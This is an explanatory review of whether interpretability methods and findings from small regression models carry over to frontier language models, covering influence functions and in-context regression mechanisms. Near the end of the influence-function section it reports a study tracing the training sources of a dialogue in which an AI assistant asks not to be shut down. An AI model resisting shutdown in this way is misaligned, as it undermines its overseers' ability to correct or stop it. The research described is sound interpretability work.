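# Whether interpretability methods validated on narrow regression models transfer to frontier language models

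## What counts as a narrow regression model, and what it means to transfer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model arrives at its outputs. A large neural network learns its computation in training, so researchers usually have no known answer to check an explanation against. They have therefore first tested many interpretability methods on very small models, often ones that predict numbers from a few inputs, where they know the right explanation in advance. How far success on these models carries over to the large language models behind ChatGPT or Claude is unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, calls the transfer from smaller models to frontier systems uncertain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that if the field limits itself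 to toy models, it may end up with methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

### Regression models and known answers

Regression is the prediction of numbers. A model receives inputs x and produces a prediction ŷ, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers stored inside it) until ŷ comes close to the true value y. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error over n examples:

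MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Squaring punishes large misses, so that one miss of 10 costs as much as a hundred misses of 1.

A *narrow regression model* is a small network or statistical model that outputs numbers on one restricted task, with inputs and a target function that the researcher knows. Ordinary least squares, the textbook case, fits a weighted sum of the inputs by picking the weights with the smallest squared error, which a formula gives exactly. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to read example pairs from an unfamiliar linear function in its prompt and predict the output for a new input. The toy model of superposition takes in a list of numbers that are mostly zero, squeezes them through a bottleneck and reconstructs them on the far side; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey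 (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use one with five inputs and a bottleneck of two numbers. And *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a network that must output 100 simple functions at once, y = x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, with only 50 neurons. (ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.)

The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained shows how much a researcher can know about such a system. They drew the inputs and the 20 weights of each function from a normal distribution, so they also knew that the least squares fit was the best possible answer to every prompt. With 20 examples in the prompt, one for each unknown weight, least squares recovers the function exactly. The transformer's error on a normalised scale was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

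Some related tasks serve the same purpose, although they are not strictly regression. They include modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face), programs that researchers compile directly into a transformer's weights, and synthetic activations, which are artificial stand-ins for the numbers a network computes internally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make such activations in *SynthSAEBench* by adding together directions from a list of 16,384 that they generated.

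These models and tasks provide *ground truth*, the correct explanation of a model, which the researcher knows because somebody built the model or its data to have it. They provide it to different degrees. With a compiled program, the researcher knows what every weight is for. With synthetic activations, the researcher knows the components they were built from, but there is no computation to explain. With a network that learned its task by training, the researcher knows which function it should compute but still has to work out how it does so.

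The 100-function network shows that the presumed correct answer can change after a method has already been validated against it. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were at first unsure what the true mechanisms in its output weights were. An earlier method had split those weights into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. Theirs found what looked like a single part, and they attributed the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. The network also looked like an example of computation in superposition, meaning that it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. According to *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), earlier work had shown that it did not do this under squared error, but a version trained on the fourth power of the error probably does.

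### What is inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). To write a paragraph, the system repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A *frontier language model* is one of the most capable general language models of its time, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 in late 2026.

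The weights of such a model stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on a particular input, and they change with every prompt. Each token starts out as a long list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, each of which compares the current position in the text with earlier positions and brings over information from the ones it weights most heavily. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so for layer ℓ

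h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where a is the output of the attention heads and f the output of the perceptron. This running sum h is the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory that the heads read from and write to. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this addition lets a researcher split the computation into separate contributions, because the stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. This is somewhat simplified, because it leaves out a rescaling step. The difficulty is that a large model has so many contributions. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a transformer with 70 billion parameters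 has thousands of attention heads across dozens of layers. The regression transformer of Garg and colleagues has the same anatomy, with 12 layers of 8 heads each, but it reads vectors instead of words and outputs one number instead of a probability for each token.

An interpretability method takes a trained model, a set of inputs and sometimes the training data, and produces a claim about the model. The claim may be a list of *features*, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, often as directions in activation space. It may be a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that carries out some behaviour. Other methods return a score for each training example, or one number for the complexity of the whole model.

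*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) distinguishes three grades of interpretability claim by the evidence each requires. Observing activations supports only claims about association. Changing them, for instance by *ablation* (removing or replacing part of the computation), supports claims about the effect of that change over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt, under a change that nobody made, remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Ground truth is one way to supply that supervision, which explains the appeal of small models.

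### Method, finding and ranking transfer

Saying that interpretability results "transfer" can mean different things. *Method transfer* means that a procedure that gives correct answers on small models also gives correct answers on large ones. *Finding transfer* means that a mechanism found in a small model is also present in a large one. *Ranking transfer* means that the method that scores best on small models also scores best on large ones.

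A method and the findings it produced can transfer separately, as modular addition illustrates. A small transformer learned to do this clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform, a strategy based on waves, and Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a case that researchers understood only in retrospect. If someone used the same tools on a large language model and correctly found that it adds in some other way, the method would have transferred but the finding would not. The finding alone would transfer if the large model did use waves but the tools missed them and a different technique found them.

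Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide a real example of ranking transfer. They trained five kinds of *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on their synthetic activations. The Matryoshka kind, which has to reconstruct the activations from nested portions of its dictionary, detected the known features best, and it also does well on SAEBench, the standard benchmark for language models. Yet its F1 score, a measure of detection on which 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974. So the order carried over even though the best method was imperfect on the synthetic activations, and the comparison involved no discovered mechanism.

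Even that order is only as reliable as the scores on the language-model side. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three SAEBench scores against synthetic data with known features. One, sparse probing, tracked true quality reasonably well. Another, spurious correlation removal, ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The problem is worse for method transfer, because confirming it directly would require correct answers for the large model, and researchers use small models because they lack those answers.

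### How the two settings differ

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that toy transformers may differ from large language models in architectural detail, learning objective, data and size. A difference hurts transfer only where a method relies on the property that differs, often as an unstated assumption. The last column of the table lists the assumption in each case.

| Property | Narrow regression models and related tasks | Frontier language models | Assumption a method may rely on |
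|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Target function known; sometimes the features or every weight as well | None for the model as a whole | Someone can check the answer |
| Number of features | From 5 to 100 in the regression networks; 16,384 in the synthetic activations | Unknown; researchers have extracted millions from large models | The list of features is short, or its length is known |
| Overlap of features | Under the researcher's control, from none to heavy | Unknown | Reading one feature does not pick up others |
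| Depth | One to three layers in most cases; 12 in the regression transformer | Dozens of layers or more | A mechanism sits in one place and takes few steps |
| Loss function | Usually squared error | Error in predicting the next token, followed by further training on other goals | Results for squared error hold for other losses |
| Convergence of training | At or near a minimum, and the researcher can check | Lowest possible loss unknown | The weights sit at a minimum of the loss |
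| Cost of retraining | Low enough to repeat at will | Too high for routine repetition | Retraining can confirm an answer |
| Number of parameters | From 15 to 9.5 million | Mostly undisclosed | One can test every component in turn |

Features can overlap more in a small model than in a large one, which makes overlap the row in the table that readers are most likely to misjudge. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap by finding each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature, then averaging across features; 0 means no overlap. Their synthetic data score about 0.15, which they estimate is what a billion features would produce in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. Five directions spread evenly over a plane, as in the smallest bottleneck network, score 0.81. The large model does, however, have many more features that can interfere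 at once.

Least squares has an exact minimum, so Garg and colleagues could see how close their transformer came to the best achievable error. Nobody knows the best achievable error for a language model, and developers stop training when the data or the budget runs out, whether or not the model has converged. The obvious way to check a claim about what a document taught the model would be to retrain it without that document, but nobody can afford to do this for thousands of documents.

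The rows of the table are better considered separately than as a single scale from small to large. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six public language models and finds that larger models are not consistently harder to interpret. The design of the attention heads mattered more. In models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly under ablation, while in models of comparable size without this sharing they were diffuse. Six models is a small sample, but the result is reason enough to ask which row of the table caused any failed transfer.

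### The gap in size, and who can look inside

The bottleneck network with five inputs has 15 parameters (ten weights and five offsets). The 100-function network has about 100,000 trained weights, and the regression transformer has 9.5 million parameters. Researchers outside the large companies mostly study open language models, whose weights anyone can download. Chanin's audit relies mainly on Gemma-2-2b, which has between two and three billion parameters. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range than most, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The top of that range is about 7,600 times the size of the regression transformer.

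It is hard to say how much larger frontier models are, since the developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts. A model with a trillion parameters (a round number, not an estimate) would be about 14 times the size of the largest model that Armstrong and colleagues studied, several hundred times the size of Gemma-2-2b and about 100,000 times the size of the regression transformer.

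Access is the harder limit. Barez and colleagues note that studying a model's internal mechanisms requires access to its activations and the ability to intervene on them, and that users of a deployed model often have neither. The developer of a closed model decides who gets that access, and everyone else sees only the input and output text. An outside researcher who validates a method on a regression network and then on an open language model still has to argue that it transfers from the open model to the closed one.

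Opinions differ on how hard that last step is. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that frontier models differ so much in training data and design that each needs its own analysis. Armstrong and colleagues are more hopeful. They transferred internal directions, such as the one that governs refusal, across 110 pairs of models by fitting a map between the two residual streams on unlabelled prompts. How well the directions transferred depended on the prompts used to fit the map. Fitting it requires activations from both models, so only the developer of a closed frontier model could try this on that model.

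## Influence functions: from least squares to language models

When a language model gives a strange answer, its developer may want to know which training documents are responsible. Retraining the model without each document would take too much computation, so an *influence function* estimates the effect of removing a document using the existing model. The technique began in statistics, where Cook and Weisberg derived it for regression models (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, 2023). Koh and Liang extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. Researchers have since applied essentially the same formula to language models with billions of parameters, so we can follow one method from simple regressions, where anyone can check its estimates by hand, to large models where direct checks are impossible.

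### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

To remove one example z gradually, subtract a small multiple ε of its loss and minimise again:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

θ(0) is the original model. At ε = 1/N, the term for z drops out of the sum, so θ(1/N) is the model trained without z. The aim is to estimate θ(1/N) without repeating the minimisation, using the rate at which the weights change with ε at ε = 0.

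At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each weight. So for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the *Hessian* of J, a square table of J's second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. For a model with one weight, H is a single number, the curvature of the loss. Multiplying a push on the weights by the inverse of H gives the resulting change in the weights. The same push moves them a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and hardly at all where it rises steeply on both sides.

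The last step is an approximation. It assumes that the weights keep moving in a straight line all the way to ε = 1/N:

θ(without z) − θ* ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Researchers usually care about some measurable quantity f, such as the loss on a test example or the probability of a particular answer. The chain rule gives the change in f:

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A training example gets a large score if its gradient lines up with the gradient of f, after H⁻¹ has corrected for curvature.

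### Three points and a line

Fitting y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5) gives θ* = Σxy / Σx² = 20/14 ≈ 1.429. Without the third point, the estimate is 5/5 = 1.000, so the true effect of removing that point is ≈ −0.429.

The line misses the third point by 5 − 3 × 1.429 = 0.714. The gradient of that point's loss is −2 × 3 × 0.714 = −4.286, and the Hessian is (2/3) × 14 = 9.333. The formula estimates the change as (1/3) × (−4.286) / 9.333 = −0.153, a little more than a third of the true change.

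The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and the third point supplies 9 of the 14 units of that curvature. Statisticians call this share the point's *leverage*, h = x²/Σx². Removing the point also removes its curvature, so the correct answer is the estimate divided by 1 − h, which is −0.153 / (5/14) = −0.429. The correction is exact because a linear model with squared error has the same curvature at every parameter value, which is not true of neural networks.

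| Point removed | First-order estimate | Leverage | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.031 | 1/14 | +0.033 |
| (2, 2) | +0.122 | 4/14 | +0.171 |
| (3, 5) | −0.153 | 9/14 | −0.429 |

The formula ranks the three points correctly by importance but gets the sizes of their influence wrong. It would be much more accurate on a larger dataset, because leverages in least squares add up to the number of weights. With one weight and a thousand points, the average leverage would be 0.001 and the typical error about 0.1%. The formula's errors in neural networks have other causes.

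### What the derivation assumes, and where it first failed

The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. It also requires an invertible Hessian, which rules out directions in which the loss is perfectly flat. Least squares meets all three conditions as long as no input duplicates another, but neural networks usually meet none. The standard fix for a non-invertible Hessian is *damping*, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry.

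Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested the formula's accuracy on neural networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Their first network sorted iris flowers into three species using one hidden layer of five neurons, small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. They picked the test flower with the highest loss and removed influential training flowers one at a time, continuing training after each removal. Then they compared the results with the formula's predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.508 without it. In a separate comparison, it fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 neurons. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, correlations for a network with 25.5 million parameters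 stayed below 0.15.

Epifano and colleagues objected to the procedure behind results that had, for a few years, seemed to show that influence functions work on small models and fail on large ones. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times, found no significant effect of width or depth, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. They also showed two plots with the same rank correlation of about 0.85, although the estimates followed the true changes closely in one and were far off in the other. Finally, they objected to starting the retraining from the finished model to save time. On handwritten digits, the test loss fluctuated during this extra training, a sign that the network had left the minimum the formula describes.

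The objection weakens the claim about width more than the general pessimism about influence functions. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their iris networks, so their experiment may not be a like-for-like repeat. Influence functions also did badly on their own larger image networks.

Basu and colleagues had themselves noticed that the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679 when they trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through the data with nothing removed. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph in 1.2 million, which is the effect they used to check influence estimates.

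### Changing the target

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the disagreement between the influence-function formula and retraining into five parts. The table gives the size of each part for two of their models, a small network that predicts the strength of concrete and a two-layer transformer language model. The sizes are distances between network outputs, so they are comparable within a column but not across columns.

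| Source of disagreement | What causes it | Concrete regression network | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining the finished model | 0.079 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the weights near their old values | 0.002 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Further training improves an unfinished model, whatever one removes | 0.082 | 61.7 |
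| Linearisation error | The formula follows a straight line | 0.000 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Software only approximates the inverse Hessian | 0.001 | 3.3 |

The first three rows account for nearly all of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues argue that these are differences between two questions, and only the last two rows are mistakes in answering. So they wrote down the question that the formula does answer, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It asks which weights would minimise

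(1/N) Σ D(new prediction on xᵢ, old prediction on xᵢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ are the weights at the end of training, whether or not they have converged. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, a distance derived from the loss; for squared error, it is the squared difference between the two predictions. The middle term favours a higher loss on z, and the last keeps the weights close to θˢ. The target is therefore a model that has forgotten one example but otherwise changed as little as possible.

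For the line fitted to three points, the old and new targets are the same. With λ = 0 and ε = 1/3, the minimum is again at a change of −0.429. The targets differ when a model is nonlinear, not trained to convergence, or damped.

The difference between them is clearest in two regression networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. One predicts the strength of concrete and the other predicts the energy needs of buildings. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples one at a time and correlated the formula's predicted changes in test loss with the measured changes.

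| Compared with | Concrete | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Continued training without the example | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Proximal Bregman response | 0.93 | 0.97 |

These are small networks on narrow numerical tasks, and the formula was already useless for predicting the results of retraining them. The method failed in the move from a linear model to a small nonlinear one, not from small models to large ones, so anyone who had validated it only on least squares would have been misled before reaching a language model.

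Bae and colleagues constructed the new target to match what the formula computes, so one may suspect that they changed the test to suit the method. They answer that the practical uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, rarely depend on exact retraining. That is fair for those uses, but a high correlation with the new target does not answer the original question of what would have happened without a document, which a developer may still ask. Barez and colleagues, reviewing the field in November 2026, also judge that the original form performs poorly in practice.

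### Reaching 52 billion parameters

The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which for a model with 52 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) first replaced it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights and never has negative curvature. They then simplified that matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

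EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that block using two tables of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then finds the principal directions of both tables and measures the actual variance of the gradients along each combined direction, which corrects some of the approximation error. To damp and invert the block, it adds λ to each variance and divides by the result.

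Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They checked its accuracy on only the smallest of these, along with three sets of image classifiers and several regression networks, including the concrete and energy tasks. For each test they scored 500 training examples and correlated the scores with the proximal Bregman response. EK-FAC's scores matched the response about as well as those from LiSSA, an older and much slower iterative method, and better than those from comparing gradients without the Hessian. This pattern held from the regression networks to the language model. They published the correlations as a bar chart, without quoting the values.

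Nobody made the same check on the three larger models. Even at 810 million parameters, the target was approximate, because Grosse and colleagues could only roughly solve the additional optimisation problem needed to compute it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also split each layer's tables into two blocks to save memory. They tested that shortcut on the smallest model, where it slightly reduced accuracy. The results at 52 billion parameters therefore rely on extrapolation from smaller models, though there is no obvious reason for the method to fail suddenly at that size.

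A deeper limit is that the new target stays close to the trained weights, so the researchers expected it to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit during training. They did not test how well it captures the parts of training that people want to understand.

### Tests by retraining

Two studies from late 2026 returned to retraining, using groups of examples instead of single ones. A group has a detectable effect on the model, unlike one sentence among millions. This kind of controlled retraining can be one stage of testing before anyone applies a method to a model too expensive to retrain.

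In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) picked a property, such as a point of grammar or a fact, and removed the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. Both models used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 architecture, and the training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. If only the first model handled a test sentence correctly, the removed sentences must have mattered, so influence scores computed on that model should rank them highly.

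Filtering worked well for grammar but less well for facts. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative context, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the training text dropped by only three to four percentage points, and only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other counted as learned with the evidence but not without it.

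The three influence methods compared differ in how they treat the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out and compares gradients directly. TrackStar replaces it with a matrix of correlations between compressed gradients. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final correction. The baseline was BM25, a keyword search formula that does not use the model. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the property.

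| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few" against "there are all" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions ("which girls ran") | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words that need a negative context | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC was best on all four points of grammar, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues' results on regression networks, where leaving out the Hessian also gave the worst scores. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the ranking of methods transfers, at least for the weakest method.

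The table's BM25 scores need careful reading because the ranking used the difference between a sentence's influence on a correct example and on its incorrect twin. For reflexives, the twins differ in one word, "himself" against "herself", which makes the task easy for a keyword search like BM25. For facts, the same method handicaps BM25 by leaving it only the differing name to search for. Its results on facts improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. Incorrect twins are not available in ordinary use. Without them, influence scores held up for three of the properties in the table ("there are" sentences, question word order and facts), but not for reflexives or words that need a negative context.

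Sentences without the property are also not necessarily mistakes, since many were related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names involved, while 19% mentioned both. The model may have learned from sentences that give only part of the fact. Verbless fragments, such as a city name and a date, made up 22% of the top ten. Most of them mentioned a correct name, so they overlap with the other two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to how they rescaled the scores. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

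One cannot tell from this design whether a method missed the real evidence or found evidence that nobody expected. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, addressed this by removing the sentences the method had chosen and retraining. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for its influence on 15 points of grammar. For each point, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from the same starting weights. As controls, they instead removed either 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. Including further checks, they retrained 270 models, which took about 5,700 GPU hours.

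Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 grammatical constructions in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12, and was also larger than the loss from removing the BM25 group. Removing the sentences selected for a construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for sentences selected for another construction. Five constructions had enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of them instead, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did.

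This is the best evidence so far that influence scores identify sentences that matter to a language model's training. Its weakness is that the largest drops came on constructions the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored 31%, below chance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that on these constructions the removal may only have shifted the models' preferences among the test's sentence templates. They also note that their experiment does not show that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

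For a linear model, Cook and Weisberg's formula predicts the size of the change when one example is removed. This ability did not transfer even to small regression networks, and no later study has recovered it for language models. Agreement with the proximal Bregman response did transfer, from regression networks to models with up to 810 million parameters. The ability to identify a group of sentences that matters has also carried over to small language models, although it is uneven for individual facts and constructions.

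### Whether a small model can stand in for a large one

Studying the effect of data on a small model takes less compute than retraining a frontier model, but it requires assuming that the large model responds in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested that assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets and measured each model's loss on six test sets. If data affects small and large models alike, a training set that gives a small model a low loss should also give a large one a low loss.

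Losses of the 57-million-parameter models generally tracked those of the 760-million-parameter models closely, although the smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. This held even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. The match was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models. It was also less reliable for individual test items than for averages.

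Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. They used TRAK, a relative of influence functions, to predict how the loss would change when they retrained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the large network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the actual changes, compared with 0.19 for predictions from a network 1,000 times smaller. The small network was almost as accurate as the large one, but neither was very accurate.

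Dai and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think their own results may hold for larger models. The inference is weak because swapping one whole training set for another is a much coarser change than removing selected sentences, and the largest language model in the study is smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues examined.

Above that size, the influential documents did change. Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of a dialogue in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. They searched only part of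 the training data and did not confirm either list by retraining. Still, someone who used the smaller model to explain the larger one's answer would have identified the wrong documents.

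## In-context linear regression and arithmetic: mechanisms looked for in language models

Influence functions are a test of whether methods transfer. To test whether findings transfer, researchers have searched language models for mechanisms first discovered in small networks, with different results in two cases. Studies of networks trained on linear regression suggested that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by running gradient descent internally, but little of this has held up in language models. Networks trained on clock arithmetic represent numbers as points on circles, and language models do something similar.

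### The regression task

*In-context learning* means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will usually translate the fourth. In the regression version, which Garg and colleagues gave their transformer, a prompt has the form

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_query

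Each x is a list of d numbers, and each y equals w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x. The network has to predict w·x_query without being given w, which changes with every prompt.

The alternative to the least squares formula is *gradient descent*, which starts from a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Developers also use gradient descent to train neural networks, so a transformer that used it to read a prompt would be running a small training process internally while its own weights stayed fixed.

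### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

For a guess w, the loss on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A step of size η against the gradient leads to w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query becomes

ŷ = w₁·x_query = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query)

An attention head computes a sum of the same shape. It turns each earlier token into a key and a value, turns the current token into a query, and adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query:

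output = Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ·query)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to make the two sums equal. Let each token hold one pair (x, y). Choose weights so that keys and queries copy the x part of a token, and values copy the y part multiplied by η/N. The head's output is then exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

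Suppose the weights are w = (2, 3), the two examples are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (1, 1) with y = 5, and the query is (1, 2). With η = 1, one step of gradient descent gives w₁ = ½ [2 (1, 0) + 5 (1, 1)] = (3.5, 2.5) and a prediction of 3.5 + 5 = 8.5. The attention head gets the same prediction without computing w₁. It takes the dot product of the query with each example's x, which gives scores of 1 and 3, and uses these scores to weight the y values, giving ½ (2 × 1 + 5 × 3) = 8.5. The true answer is 8, so a single step comes close but is not exact.

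The construction uses *linear* attention, which leaves out the softmax that ordinary attention applies to the match scores to make them positive and add up to one.

To test directly whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each. After they corrected for one arbitrary scaling factor, the trained weights matched the construction. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a model with the same loss. On inputs larger than any it had seen in training, the trained layer failed in the same way as gradient descent.

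In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) explained why training leads a linear-attention layer to perform one step of gradient descent. They proved that this gives the lowest possible loss for such a layer when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The best predictions on their noisy data would come from *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. But that requires inverting a matrix, which a single linear-attention layer cannot do, and a gradient step is the closest it can get. The result holds even if a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, generates the y values. Mahankali and colleagues think this is because the architecture prevents the layer from using more complicated structure.

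The proof also gives a reason to doubt that the finding will transfer. If a single layer implements gradient descent because it can do nothing better, a deeper model may well do something else.

### What deeper regression transformers compute

Deeper regression transformers compute something other than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues' models with two or five linear-attention layers outperformed the same number of gradient steps. Their predictions fitted a variant called GD++, in which each layer also multiplies the inputs by (I − γXXᵀ), where X is the table of inputs and γ is a small constant. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, which evens out the curvature of the loss so that each step makes more progress. For the five-layer model, only the predictions matched GD++, because a simple rescaling no longer aligned the weights.

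Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, used standard transformers with softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons. They compared the models' predictions with those of textbook algorithms on prompts with too few examples to determine w. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like least squares. A 16-layer model's predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01. The best description of the mechanism therefore changed with depth even among regression models.

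Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results with *probes*, small models trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's activations. They probed for the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which appears in the gradient step above, and for the least squares estimate of w. The probes could read the sum from about layer 7 and the estimate from about layer 12, the order in which one would compute them by hand. A nonlinear probe worked better than a linear one, so the network did not store these quantities in the simple form that the hand-built constructions use. The probes also cannot show which algorithm the network runs, because gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all use Σ yᵢxᵢ.

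A rival account came from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They proposed that transformers use a *second-order* method, which takes account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Their main example is iterative Newton, which finds the inverse that least squares needs by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

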